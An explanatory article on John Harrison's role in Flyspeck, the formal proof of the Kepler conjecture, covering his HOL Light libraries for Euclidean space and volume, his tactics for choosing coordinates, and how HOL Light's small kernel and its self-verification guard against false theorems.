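# John Harrison's role in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture

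## What was Flyspeck, and what did John Harrison contribute to it?

Flyspeck was a project to have a computer check every step of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal-sized balls in space is denser than the pyramid stacking used for cannonballs. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced the project in January 2003 and led it until its completion on 10 August 2014. The official account, with 22 authors, came out in 2017. Most of the checking ran in HOL Light, a program that John Harrison of Intel wrote and maintained. Harrison also wrote most of the general mathematics of space that the project's own proofs rely on, such as the theory of volume and of convex sets. Other people wrote most of the parts specific to the Kepler problem.

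### The conjecture and its referees

Johannes Kepler made the claim in 1611, in a booklet on why snowflakes have six corners. The cannonball pyramid, or face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no lattice packing, in which the centres form a regularly repeating grid, does better, but this left the irregular packings. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth worked out the first detailed strategy for the whole problem, and he was the first to suggest using a computer. Several people announced proofs that failed. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) recalls answering one such proof, by Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley, with a paper of explicit counterexamples.

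So when Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, referees had reason to be careful. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. Hales wrote well over 50,000 lines of code, and Ferguson separately wrote 137,000 lines of C, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* by Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009). Twelve referees worked on the proof for years. They found the assertions they tested essentially correct, but they could not test everything and eventually gave up, exhausted. A University of Pittsburgh press release, *The Changing Nature of Proof* (2006), puts their confidence at 99 per cent. The full proof was published in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without the referees' complete certification.

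At the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore in January 2003, Hales announced that he would seek a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, "in an effort to bypass the referees", as he later put it. According to the Flyspeck code repository, the name came from searching an English dictionary for words with the letters f, p and k in that order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". The Kepler proof suited formalization. Hales (2006) pointed out in *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project* that it depends on relatively few results from elsewhere, and any borrowed results must be formally proved too.

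### What a formal proof involves

A formal proof is written out in a fixed logic, all the way down to the axioms, so that a program can check every step. In published proofs, by contrast, mathematicians skip what a trained reader can fill in, rely on geometrical intuition and cite textbooks. To formalise such a proof, people first expand it in much greater detail and then transcribe it, lemma by lemma, into a proof assistant, a program for building and checking formal proofs. HOL Light is a proof assistant that uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions or all sets as well as about all numbers. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create theorems.

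The user of a proof assistant writes a proof script, which is code that leads the assistant to a theorem by calling larger routines. These routines generate the individual inferences, so nobody types them by hand. In HOL Light, a proof script is an ordinary program in the language OCaml. Flyspeck runs to billions of inferences, as Mark Adams, one of its two project managers, told a mailing list for HOL users five weeks after the project ended.

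Scripts would still be far too long without a library, a stock of definitions and already proved theorems that later proofs can use. Much of any library would look absurdly obvious in a textbook. In *The HOL Light Theory of Euclidean Space*, Harrison (2012) lists library theorems stating that π is greater than zero and that any two points lie on a line. The automatic routines usually cannot find such facts unaided, so a person has to prove them once and name them. Harrison also warns against judging a library by its famous theorems. He compares four of these, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, with four obscure technical results, and reckons that the obscure ones took considerably more work.

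### The theorem

The formal version of the conjecture is about counting. Give every ball radius 1 and describe a packing by the set V of the balls' centres, so that any two different points of V lie at least 2 apart. Then for every packing V there is a real number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

|V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The left side is the number of centres inside an open ball of radius r around the origin, which serves as a container.

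The traditional statement follows from comparing volumes. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so n balls fill a fraction n/r³ of the container, apart from those that stick out at the edge. Dividing the inequality by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. The term cr² allows for the edge effects, which grow only as fast as the container's surface. The condition r ≥ 1 excludes tiny containers, where the inequality can fail because a ball at the origin still contributes one centre while the right side approaches zero as r shrinks.

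The team formalised only the weaker claim, in which c may depend on the packing. One c works for all packings, and Hales cites an informal calculation that arrived at 24,373. The theorem also does not identify the packings that reach the maximum density. There are infinitely many, since one can shift the hexagonal layers of the cannonball pyramid into different hollows without losing density.

Hales and his collaborators deliberately stated the theorem without using volume, so a reader needs to understand only distance, counting, π and a square root to know what they proved. The proof does use volumes extensively, and it depends on Harrison's library for them.

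### Four parts and the people who did them

The proof assumes that a denser packing exists and derives a contradiction. It cuts space into cells fitted to the packing, which reduces the problem to a single ball and its near neighbours. In a counterexample, the arrangement of these neighbours would give a planar graph (a network of points and lines drawn without crossings) that meets a long list of conditions. Hales calls such a graph tame. A computer search produces all the tame graphs, and for each one, linear programs (optimisation problems with only linear constraints) show that no arrangement of balls could have that graph. The proof also uses nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in at most six variables, the number of edges of a tetrahedron.

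*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into four parts: the text, meaning everything argued in ordinary mathematics, and three bodies of computer calculation. The paper lists its authors alphabetically after Hales, so the order doesn't indicate who did what. The credits in the Flyspeck team's August 2014 announcement and Hales's 2022 retrospective provide that information.

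Hoang Le Truong was the chief formaliser of the text part, with eight others named under him, many of them from a group in Hanoi. Major work on it began in 2008. The formalisers followed the blueprint proof, Hales's rewritten version in the book *Dense Sphere Packings*, which changed as they worked. At one stage Hales's revision reached nearly 600 pages. A new way of dividing space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, made the proof shorter but required longer computer calculations.

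Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved that the classification of tame graphs is complete, which was the first major part of the project to be finished. They used the proof assistant Isabelle, while the rest of the final proof is in HOL Light.

Steven Obua began verifying the linear programs in his doctoral thesis, and Alexey Solovyev finished the work. The announcement credits Victor Magron, Sean McLaughlin and Roland Zumkeller with work on the nonlinear inequalities, under Solovyev as chief programmer. Hales gives Solovyev more credit, acknowledging that others contributed but calling him "entirely responsible" for formalising the inequalities in HOL Light.

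Harrison's name appears under none of the four parts. It has a line to itself, "HOL Light libraries and support".

The project relied more on HOL Light at the end than it had halfway through. When Hales and colleagues reported on their progress in 2009, they were using three proof assistants: HOL Light for the text, Coq for the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle for the graphs and the linear programs. They ultimately wanted the whole proof in a single one. By 2014 Solovyev had done the inequalities and the linear programs in HOL Light. Harrison did not do this work, but it meant that three of the four parts now relied on his program.

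### Harrison's share

The credit line is only five words long, but the other sources agree with it. Hales calls Harrison "the primary contributor to HOL Light libraries" and lists libraries on trigonometry, differential calculus in several variables, measure (the general theory of length, area and volume) and integration, convex sets, and polyhedra. He also credits Harrison with powerful tactics, which are programs that reduce a statement to be proved to simpler ones. One of them lets the user pick convenient coordinates. With Zumkeller, Harrison developed a tool for finding theorems in the library. The tool mattered because a script has to cite nearly every theorem by name, and Hales writes that searching took up much of the time spent on scripts. Hales kept a record of about ten thousand of his own searches.

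The library was still being built when Harrison wrote the 2009 progress report with Hales, McLaughlin, Nipkow, Obua and Zumkeller. The six judged the whole project about half complete. They reported that HOL Light by then provided a close match to the background that the blueprint proof assumed, but they still lacked a way to compute the volumes of particular solids. The Kepler proof needs only a few of these volumes, such as those of a ball, a tetrahedron and a right circular cone.

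Hales says he chose HOL Light on the advice of Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch specialist in formal proof, and lists its advantages as a well-developed theory of real analysis, ease of learning, and no boundary between proof scripts and other code. In the 2017 account, Hales and colleagues add that its large libraries, including integration in several dimensions, made it particularly suitable, but they also say that the standard library grew to its present extent "largely under the influence of Flyspeck". When Hales chose HOL Light in 2003, it had a good theory of the real line but no general theory of space. Harrison provided that theory after Hales had committed to the system.

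Harrison has given two dates for the start of the formalisation of Euclidean space in HOL Light. In the slides of a 2011 talk, *The HOL Light formalization of Euclidean space*, he traces it to a discussion at New York University in February 2004 about how to formalise space in HOL Light to support Flyspeck. In the 2012 paper he writes that it started in 2005. The earlier date fits the other evidence better. *A HOL theory of Euclidean space*, the paper with the first results, which Harrison published at a conference in Oxford in August 2005, says the idea arose at a seminar at New York University, in conversation with McLaughlin and Hales. It also cites emails from November 2004 in which the logician Robert Solovay, at Harrison's request, worked out a method for proving facts about vectors. So the idea dates from February 2004 and some of the work from that autumn, and 2005 is probably the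 year the library first became public.

In his 2005 paper, Harrison credits Hales with the first serious formalisation of space of arbitrary dimension, which Hales built in HOL Light for Flyspeck. Hales had also proved the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Harrison had not proved this theorem, but his theory included material that Hales's lacked. Harrison also encoded space differently, making the dimension part of a vector's type, and his version grew into the standard library. He named a theory of integration for Flyspeck as one of his two priorities.

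### The library in numbers

The 2012 paper, printed in the journal in 2013, inventories the library, which then had sixteen files of proof scripts totaling 118,185 lines. The files are grouped by subject below.

| Subject | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and measure | integration, measure | 23,676 |
| Convex sets and polyhedra | convex, polytope | 23,255 |
| Complex numbers and complex analysis | complexes, canal, cauchy | 19,948 |
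| Real analysis; functions such as sine and exponential | realanalysis, transcendentals | 19,209 |
| Topology, including Brouwer's theorem and the Jordan curve theorem | topology, dimension | 18,386 |
| Vectors, matrices and determinants | vectors, determinants | 9,774 |
| Derivatives in several variables | derivatives | 2,466 |
| Preliminaries and geometric algebra | misc, clifford | 1,471 |

Harrison also gives a total of 9,724 named theorems, but this includes the core of HOL Light and other background libraries, so these sixteen files contain fewer.

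By his own account, Harrison wrote most of the scripts, but others contributed too. Lars Schewe wrote much of the theory of convex and affine sets, including Radon's theorem, which concerns splitting a set of points into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. Marco Maggesi, with Graziano Gentili, Gianni Ciolli and others, extended the complex analysis to higher derivatives and two theorems of Cartan. Valentina Bruno added further classical results to the complex analysis, such as the maximum modulus principle. In the 2011 slides, Harrison also thanks Hales and the Flyspeck group for many lemmas and much of the motivation.

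Some of the library has little to do with packing balls. Harrison wrote it partly for Flyspeck and partly because he wanted a well-rounded theory, and he proved most theorems for any number of dimensions although Flyspeck needed only three. Hales writes that outside Harrison's libraries, the team stated most lemmas as narrowly as the Kepler proof allowed and avoided matrices and the general Jordan curve theorem altogether, both of which are in Harrison's files. The complex analysis, about a sixth of the lines, has no obvious place in the Kepler argument beyond the basic functions that the library builds on it.

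Hales puts the whole project at about half a million lines of proof scripts and an estimated 20 work years. The estimate of work years is rough and unlikely to come from recorded hours, since Hales had forecast the same figure in 2006, and he and his co-authors repeated it in 2009, when they thought the project was half done. Dividing Harrison's 118,185 lines by the half million would not give his share of the work, because the library belongs to the HOL Light distribution and serves other projects, the inventory predates the end of Flyspeck by more than two years, and line counts are a poor measure for Harrison, whose proofs Hales singles out as compact.

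Harrison's involvement also continued after the announcement. He rebuilt the treatment of limits in his analysis library to bring it closer to that of other proof assistants, and the Flyspeck scripts needed updating to run on the new version.

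## How did Harrison's library and tools make proofs about space practical?

HOL Light assigns every expression a type, such as "real number" or "set of real numbers", and rejects expressions whose parts have incompatible types. Users can build new types from existing types, but not from numbers. This makes N-dimensional space awkward to represent, because a point in it is a row of N real numbers, and HOL Light has no direct way to express "the type of rows of length N" when N can be any number.

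Some other proof assistants do not have this problem, because they allow types that depend on numbers, as Coq does, or use set theory, as Mizar does. In his 2005 paper, Harrison argued against switching to one of them, partly because people had already put so much work into libraries and tools for systems like HOL Light.

Hales had got around the obstacle by putting vectors of every dimension into one large type and treating those of dimension N as a subset. Harrison thought this workable but disappointing, because it makes little use of the type system. A theorem about three-dimensional vectors has to include the assumption that its vectors belong to the right subset, and anyone who uses the theorem has to prove that they do. Another option was to define a separate type for each dimension, but that meant repeating much the same definitions and proofs for the plane and for space.

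### A type in place of a number

Harrison's solution relies on type variables, which can appear in HOL Light theorems and stand for any type. He represents the number 3 by a type with exactly three elements. Only the number of elements matters. A vector in three-dimensional space is then a function that assigns a real number to each element, and these three numbers are the vector's coordinates. HOL Light writes the type of such vectors as `real^3`.

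A general theorem is about `real^N`, where N is a type variable. To get the version for ordinary space, the user replaces N with the three-element type, without needing a new proof. Where a formula needs N as a number, as in a sum over all the coordinates, the function `dimindex` counts the elements of the type. Harrison also defined a way to number the coordinates from 1 to N, so users can mostly ignore the encoding.

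A user could also replace N with an infinite type, such as the natural numbers, but many theorems about space fail in infinitely many dimensions. Harrison defined `real^N` so that an infinite index type counts as having size 1, which makes the resulting space a copy of the real line. The space therefore has finite dimension whatever N is, and theorems don't need "N is finite" as a condition.

Matrices illustrate the benefit. Harrison treats a matrix with M rows and N columns as a vector of M rows, each of which is a vector in `real^N`. His multiplication operation takes an M × N matrix and an N × P matrix, with the same type variable N in both, and gives an M × P matrix. If someone tries to multiply two 2 × 3 matrices, N would have to be 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so HOL Light reports a type error before any proof begins. With Hales's encoding, HOL Light would accept the expression,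 and the user would discover the mistake only later, when they could not prove the conditions on the dimensions.

Harrison's approach makes proofs by induction on dimension harder. Such a proof establishes a statement for dimension 1 and then shows that it carries over from each dimension to the next. HOL Light supports induction on numbers, but N is a type in this approach, so that induction doesn't apply to it directly. Harrison ran into this problem when proving that every closed N-dimensional box is compact, meaning that every sequence of points in the box has a subsequence converging to a point of the box. He worked around it by staying inside `real^N`, considering only points whose coordinates after the k-th are all zero, and using induction on k up to N. In 2005 he called such arguments perhaps the "main weakness" of his approach, and in 2012 he still described them as intricate.

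A smaller nuisance is that a one-dimensional vector and a real number have different types. The library needs functions to convert between them, and Harrison found it somewhat tedious to redefine notions such as the integral for ordinary real numbers.

### Volume and the dull lemmas

In 2009, Hales and colleagues thought volume was perhaps the most important concept to formalise. Harrison defined it through the gauge integral, also known as the Kurzweil–Henstock integral. As in the Riemann integral taught in calculus courses, one cuts a region into small boxes, multiplies the function's value at a point in each box by the size of the box, and adds up the results. Riemann's definition sets one maximum size for all the boxes, but the gauge integral lets the maximum vary from point to point, so the boxes can be much smaller where the function is irregular. This makes it possible to integrate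 many more functions, including every function that can be integrated with Lebesgue's theory, the modern standard.

The volume of a set is then the integral of the function that equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. Harrison derived the usual rules from this definition. For example, if two sets overlap only in a set of volume zero, the volume of their union is the sum of their volumes. The Kepler proof needs this kind of rule because it divides space into cells, and neighbouring cells share faces. The Flyspeck team then added formulas for particular shapes. One, according to Hales and colleagues, gives the volume of the part of a ball inside the cone over a spherical triangle, using only the triangle's angles.

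Harrison remarked that obscure lemmas took more work than famous theorems. His obscure examples include an approximation to π with an error of at most 1/2³² and a description of the interior of a polyhedron in terms of the half-spaces that define it. This makes sense because textbooks often skip such dull facts, while a formaliser can often choose among several published proofs of a famous theorem. For Brouwer's theorem, Harrison picked a proof by Harold Kuhn that requires cutting a cube only into smaller cubes. The usual alternative requires cutting a simplex, the N-dimensional version of a triangle, into smaller simplices, which is harder to formalise.

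Dull facts also have exceptions that people forget. For example, if one plane lies inside another, the two planes are the same. In the library, a plane is the set of points x satisfying a·x = b, for some vector a and number b. But if a is zero, this set is the whole of space when b is zero and empty otherwise, and the formal lemma has to allow for both cases. When a theorem remains true in such cases, Harrison thinks it is arguably worth proving it without a condition that rules them out, because otherwise people have to check the condition every time they use the theorem.

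### Choosing convenient axes

To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, a mathematician might start by placing one corner at the origin "without loss of generality". Readers accept this because moving a triangle does not change its angles, but HOL Light requires a proof of that fact, because Harrison's library defines angles using dot products, which are in turn defined using coordinates.

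When Hales formalised the Jordan curve theorem, he found that "formal proofs by symmetry are much harder than anticipated" and needed nearly a hundred lemmas to show that the symmetries preserved all the relevant structures. Harrison's *Without Loss of Generality* (2009) quotes this complaint and describes tactics that automate most of the work.

The simplest of these tactics moves a chosen point to the origin. Suppose the user wants to prove a statement about every triangle ABC by placing A at the origin. Proving that special case is enough if, for every shift a, the statement for the point a + A is equivalent to the statement for A. But shifting A alone changes the triangle, because B and C stay where they are.

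The tactic solves this problem by rewriting the quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Every point y is the point y − a shifted by a, so a statement about all points B is equivalent to the same statement about all points a + B. After the tactic rewrites the quantifiers for B and C this way, all three corners are shifted by a.

It then removes the shift using a stored list of theorems. One is that the angle formed by three points stays the same when all three move by a. For an operation that produces a point, the stored theorem moves the shift outside the operation. For example, the midpoint of a + x and a + y is a plus the midpoint of x and y. The tactic applies these theorems from the inside of the formula outwards until no shifts remain. It also handles sets of points, using theorems about convex hulls, volumes and so on. A user who wants to prove that every ball of radius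 r has volume 4πr³/3 can use one command to reduce the problem to balls centred at the origin.

Somebody still has to prove the invariance theorems for each concept, but only once, and every later proof can use them. If a formula contains a concept that has no stored theorem, the tactic may leave the user to prove part of the equivalence by hand. The tactic cannot create a false theorem, because the kernel checks every inference.

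Another stored list deals with rotations and other linear maps. Harrison gave each theorem in it the most general natural condition he could. For example, the theorem about convex hulls holds for any linear map, while the one about angles assumes that the map preserves lengths. A tactic can use this list to turn a chosen vector onto a chosen axis.

Reflections also preserve lengths, but they do not always preserve the cross product, which takes two vectors in space and produces a third at right angles to both. The cross product of the unit vectors along the x and y axes is the unit vector along the z axis. A reflection in the horizontal plane leaves the first two vectors unchanged, so their cross product still points up, but the reflected z vector points down. The theorem for the cross product therefore requires a true rotation. In the slides for his 2009 talk on the subject, Harrison mentions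 that division of complex numbers also requires one. The tactic handles both by choosing a rotation whenever the space has at least two dimensions. On a line, a rotation is not always enough, since only a reflection turns −3 into 3, but cross products and complex numbers do not arise there.

### Two circles in a plane

Harrison developed most of these tactics in response to questions from Truong Nguyen on the Flyspeck mailing list. The problem that prompted them concerns two circles in a plane, where the plane can lie anywhere in space and at any angle. The circles have different centres and radii a and b. The distance between the centres is at most a + b and greater than the difference between the radii. The goal is to prove that the plane contains two points, each at distance a from one centre and b from the other, whose midpoint lies on the line through the centres. (If the circles only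 touch, the two points coincide.)

This is school geometry, but in coordinates it is unpleasant. The two centres have six coordinates between them, and the tilted plane adds an equation that all the points must satisfy. Harrison simplifies the problem in four steps:

1. A tactic moves the plane to z = 0, so that the third coordinate of every relevant point is zero.
2. Another tactic drops this coordinate and turns the problem into one about `real^2`. It can do so because Harrison stated the invariance theorems for maps between spaces of different dimensions, including the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y, 0).
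3. The origin tactic moves one centre to (0, 0).
4. The rotation tactic puts the other centre at (u, 0), where u is not negative.

In between, the user only has to rearrange the formula a little. The six coordinates of the centres have become a single number u, the distance between them. An intersection point (x, y) has to satisfy

x² + y² = a² and (x − u)² + y² = b²

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = (u² + a² − b²)/(2u), and then y² = a² − x². The conditions on the distance between the centres guarantee that a² − x² is not negative. If the centres are 5 apart and the radii are 3 and 4, then x = (25 + 9 − 16)/10 = 1.8 and y² = 9 − 3.24 = 5.76, so the circles meet at (1.8, 2.4) and (1.8, −2.4). Their midpoint, (1.8, 0), lies on the line through the centres.

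In 2009 Harrison listed changes of scale as a possible extension. By the 2012 paper, the tool could also handle these.

### Proving vector facts and finding old theorems

Harrison wrote procedures to prove automatically some facts about vectors that need no geometrical insight. The simplest procedure compares vectors coordinate by coordinate. For harder facts, he implemented a reduced version of a method that Robert Solovay had worked out for him. The full method covers a very broad class of statements, but Harrison thought it was probably impractical.

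The reduced version turns a statement about vectors into one about real numbers. Take the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that x·y is at most the length of x times the length of y. The procedure writes y as hx + v, where h is a number and v is a vector at right angles to x. Let p be x·x and c be v·v, neither of which can be negative. Then x·y = hp and y·y = h²p + c, so the inequality becomes

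hp ≤ √p · √(h²p + c)

The remaining inequality contains no vectors. It is obvious if hp is negative, and otherwise squaring both sides reduces it to 0 ≤ cp. HOL Light proved it differently. Harrison passed the problem to an external optimisation program, which searched for a way to express the result through sums of squares, and HOL Light then checked the answer. The final step took about four and a half seconds.

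The procedure treats c as any non-negative number, which assumes that there is always another vector at right angles to the rest. It therefore proves only statements that are also true in infinitely many dimensions. On a line, for instance, (x·y)² always equals (x·x)(y·y), but the procedure cannot prove this because the equation is false in the plane.

Harrison and Zumkeller built a tool that searches the library for theorems by part of their name or by a pattern in their statement, such as a particular operation applied to vectors. Users can combine several conditions and restrict the search to one module. Hales found the tool very effective with practice. It probably mattered most to people who had not written the library, many of whom worked on Flyspeck.

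### Limits and reuse

In 2012 Harrison acknowledged gaps in the library. It had only fairly weak results on multiple integrals, which are computed by integrating over one variable at a time, and only rudimentary results on changes of variable. It had nothing on curved spaces in general and no serious algebraic topology. Most theorems applied only to `real^N`, and he sometimes wished he had proved them more generally.

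According to Hales, the later change to limits that required updates to the Flyspeck scripts was a switch from nets to filters. Nets generalise sequences by allowing index sets other than the natural numbers, while filters use families of sets to express the same idea of approaching a limit.

Harrison hoped people would reuse the library in other systems, and by then they had already started. In March 2009, Amine Chaieb announced in *Multivariate analysis in Isabelle/HOL* that more than 13,000 lines of proofs adapted from HOL Light were available in Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson later ported much more, translating the proofs by hand because automatic translation relies on low-level encodings and rarely gives natural-looking results. By the time of a 2017 talk, *Porting the HOL Light Analysis Library*, a substantial fraction of the HOL Light library was in Isabelle, which then had about 7,400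 named theorems in analysis.

Only part of Harrison's encoding carried over to Isabelle. *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right* (2014), by Jesús Aransay and Jose Divasón, uses Isabelle's version of his vectors, indexed by a finite type, and credits him with pointing out the advantages of this representation. But in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018), Paulson translates one of Harrison's theorems by replacing `real^N` with an arbitrary Euclidean space. In Isabelle this can be the real numbers, the complex numbers or a space of vectors, which avoids some of the duplication Harrison had found tedious.

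Reuse continued as HOL Light became more general. *Porting the HOL Light metric space library* (Paulson, 2023) describes moving about 1,335 more lemmas to Isabelle. Harrison had also suggested importing the library into Coq, now called Rocq. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) contributes to connecting the two systems.

Other proof assistants adopted the library's theorems more readily than its tactics for choosing axes. In April 2023 Marco Maggesi, who had contributed to the HOL Light library, asked on an Isabelle mailing list whether Isabelle had similar tactics. Manuel Eberl replied that people had discussed porting them but that, to his knowledge, nobody had done so. Dominique Unruh then shared a general "without loss of generality" command. It organises the argument, but users have to justify the simplification themselves, a step that Harrison had automated for geometry.

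The library and the Flyspeck proofs also became training data. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) used machine learning to predict which earlier theorems would help to prove a new one. They passed these theorems to automatic provers, programs that search for a proof without human guidance. To imitate the project's growth, they tested the system on 14,185 theorems in order, letting it learn only from earlier ones. It proved 39 per cent of them within 30 seconds each on a 14-processor computer.

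When Kaliszyk and Urban instead supplied the theorems that the human proof had used, a combination of seven methods proved 50 per cent in the same time. So choosing the right theorems was only part of the difficulty. Together, all the methods they tried proved 56 per cent. A one-line fact about π counts the same as Brouwer's theorem in these figures, so they do not show how much work the system could have saved the formalisers. Some of the automatic proofs were simpler than the human ones, and some revealed duplicate theorems in the library. AI has since progressed from proving individual lemmas to formalising long stretches of textbooks, such as the seven chapters covered in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026).

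## Why believe a theorem that HOL Light has accepted?

Harrison's tactics and Flyspeck's proof scripts are long programs, and some of this code almost certainly contains mistakes. HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines of OCaml, and no other code can create theorems. A mistake outside the kernel can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot make a false statement a theorem.

### How the kernel guards theorems

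Specialists call this design the LCF approach, after Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his research assistants built in the 1970s. It relies on the programming language's type system. Every value in OCaml has a type, such as integer or string, and a programmer can restrict which code may construct values of a given type. HOL Light has a type `thm` for theorems, and only the kernel can construct its values. Other code can read a theorem, store it or pass it to a function, but it can get a new one only by calling the kernel. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison compares this to an operating system, where only the kernel may run in privileged mode.

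An inference rule in HOL Light is a function that returns a theorem. `TRANS`, for example, takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns s = u. If the two middle terms differ, it raises an error and returns no theorem.

In *HOL Light* (2009), Harrison gives the example of a much larger routine, for real arithmetic. With one command, it proves that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. The routine's code fills several dozen pages, but nobody has to read it to trust the result. If the code contains a bug, the routine will normally end in an error. At worst, it returns a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, and a simple comparison catches this.

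A script can also declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel keeps a list of axioms, so anyone can see whether a script has added to it.

HOL Light's kernel checks each proof step as it happens and normally keeps no record of it, which saves a lot of storage in a proof as long as Flyspeck's. Some other proof assistants write out the whole proof so that a small separate program can check it. HOL Light users who want a record can modify the kernel to produce one.

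### Ten rules and three axioms

The kernel has ten rules of inference. In the table, λx. t means the function that takes x to t.

| Rule | Given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `REFL` | any term t | t = t |
| `TRANS` | s = t and t = u | s = u |
| `MK_COMB` | s = t and u = v | s(u) = t(v) |
| `ABS` | s = t | (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| `BETA` | the term (λx. t)x | (λx. t)x = t |
| `ASSUME` | any statement p | p, under the assumption p |
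| `EQ_MP` | p ⇔ q and p | q |
| `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` | q proved from p, and p proved from q | p ⇔ q |
| `INST` | a theorem with variables | the same theorem with terms in their place |
| `INST_TYPE` | a theorem with type variables | the same theorem with types in their place |

HOL Light defines "and", "not" and "for all" using equality, so none of the rules mentions them. "True" is the statement that the function λp. p equals itself. "P holds for every x" means that P equals the function that returns "true" for every x. "False" is the statement that every statement holds. A single bug in the kernel could therefore be serious, because anyone who used it to prove "false" could then use `INST` to prove any statement, including both the Kepler conjecture and its negation.

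The three axioms are the system's mathematical assumptions. Extensionality, in effect, makes two functions equal if they give equal values for every input. The axiom of choice provides an operator that takes any property and picks an object with that property, if there is one. The axiom of infinity gives one of the basic types infinitely many members.

The kernel also has one rule for defining constants and another for types. A new constant abbreviates an existing expression, and users can introduce the real numbers only by constructing them from types they already have. Harrison's theory of vectors and volumes therefore needs no axioms of its own.

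HOL Light has no rule for turning an equation around, so it has to derive r = l from l = r. The derivation treats equality as a function that takes its two arguments one at a time, with l = r as shorthand for (=) applied to l and then to r.

1. Reflexivity (`REFL`) gives (=) = (=), because the equality function equals itself.
2. Congruence (`MK_COMB`) combines this with l = r to give (=) l = (=) r. Both sides are functions that still need a second argument.
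3. Reflexivity gives l = l.
4. Congruence combines steps 2 and 3, supplying l as the second argument on both sides. The result is (l = l) ⇔ (r = l).
5. Equality replacement (`EQ_MP`) takes steps 4 and 3. Since l = l holds, so does r = l.

If a programmer mistakenly passed in l = r instead of l = l in step 5, `EQ_MP` would compare it with the left side of step 4 and raise an error because the two differ.

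### Who checks the kernel?

This argument assumes that the kernel is correct. According to Harrison, older versions of HOL, the family of proof assistants that includes HOL Light, had two kinds of error.

One error was in the logic's rule for defining constants, which allowed a definition to contain a type variable that did not appear in the constant's type. This leads to a contradiction. Let c abbreviate "any two members of the type α are equal". The constant c is either true or false, and its type does not mention α. But c is true if α is replaced with a type that has a single member, and false if α is replaced with the type of truth values, which has two.

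The other kind was in the code, which sometimes failed to rename variables. HOL treats two variables as different if they have the same name but different types. For example, in the function λx. x, the first x can be a truth value while the second has type α. The function then ignores its argument and always returns the second x, so it is a theorem that the function's value at any truth value y is x. If α is replaced with the type of truth values, the kernel has to rename the first x. Otherwise the two become the same variable, and the function returns its argument instead. The theorem would then become y = x for any two truth values, so true would equal false.

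Harrison set out to prove that HOL Light's kernel is free of such errors, and he did the work in HOL Light itself. He chose it over a system with a stronger logic simply because he knew it best.

Harrison first described the kernel inside the logic, defining types and terms as data and copying most of the OCaml functions almost line by line. The function that replaces type variables was the hardest to copy because it uses exceptions to interrupt a computation when two variables clash. Functions in the logic cannot do that, so his version returns either a result or a value indicating the clash.

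Harrison then gave the logic a meaning in terms of sets. Each type stands for a set, and each term stands for a member of the set for its type. He proved that applying any of the ten rules to true statements gives another true statement, so every provable statement is true. Since "false" is not true, the rules cannot prove it, so the logic is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can express a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so HOL Light cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The obstacle is that HOL Light cannot prove there is a set large enough to contain all the sets its types represent. The axiom of infinity requires an infinite set, such as the natural numbers, and the logic also has a type for sets of natural numbers, another for sets of those sets, and so on, each strictly larger than the one before.

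Harrison therefore proved two slightly different results:

- HOL Light proves that its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. The basic type can then have just one member, which makes every type built from it finite. Truth values form a set of 2, functions from truth values to truth values a set of 4, and properties of those functions a set of 16. Any infinite set has room for all of these, and the full logic provides one.
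- HOL Light with one extra axiom proves that its full logic is consistent. The axiom provides a universe larger than the set of natural numbers. Whenever a set is smaller than this universe, so is the collection of all its subsets. Standard set theory proves that such a universe exists, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

Leaving out the axiom of infinity makes little difference to the bugs that worried Harrison. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables. Such bugs produce a contradiction with or without an infinite set, as in the example above, which uses only true and false.

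A bug in HOL Light might still have let Harrison "prove" that HOL Light has no bugs, but he thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed in any other work would first show up in this proof. Steven Obua also made it possible to export HOL Light proofs to Isabelle, which is unlikely to have the same bugs because its internal organisation is very different.

### From a model to machine code

Harrison called his 2006 work a proof of concept. It did not cover the rules for defining constants and types, one of which had caused the contradiction with c. It also described a simplified version of the code. For example, the real kernel saves memory by reusing unchanged parts of a term, while the model always builds a new copy. Harrison also knew that OCaml programs could, at the time, alter the letters of a string after creating it. HOL Light stores names as strings, so its protection of types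 and terms was imperfect.

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), filled the largest gap by covering definitions. They worked in HOL4, another member of the HOL family, and treated soundness separately from consistency. A rule is sound if it leads only from truths to truths. Gödel's theorem does not stop a system from proving its own rules sound, because the theorem applies only to consistency. They proved that the full logic is consistent if a suitable universe of sets exists, and stated this condition in the theorem instead of adding an axiom.

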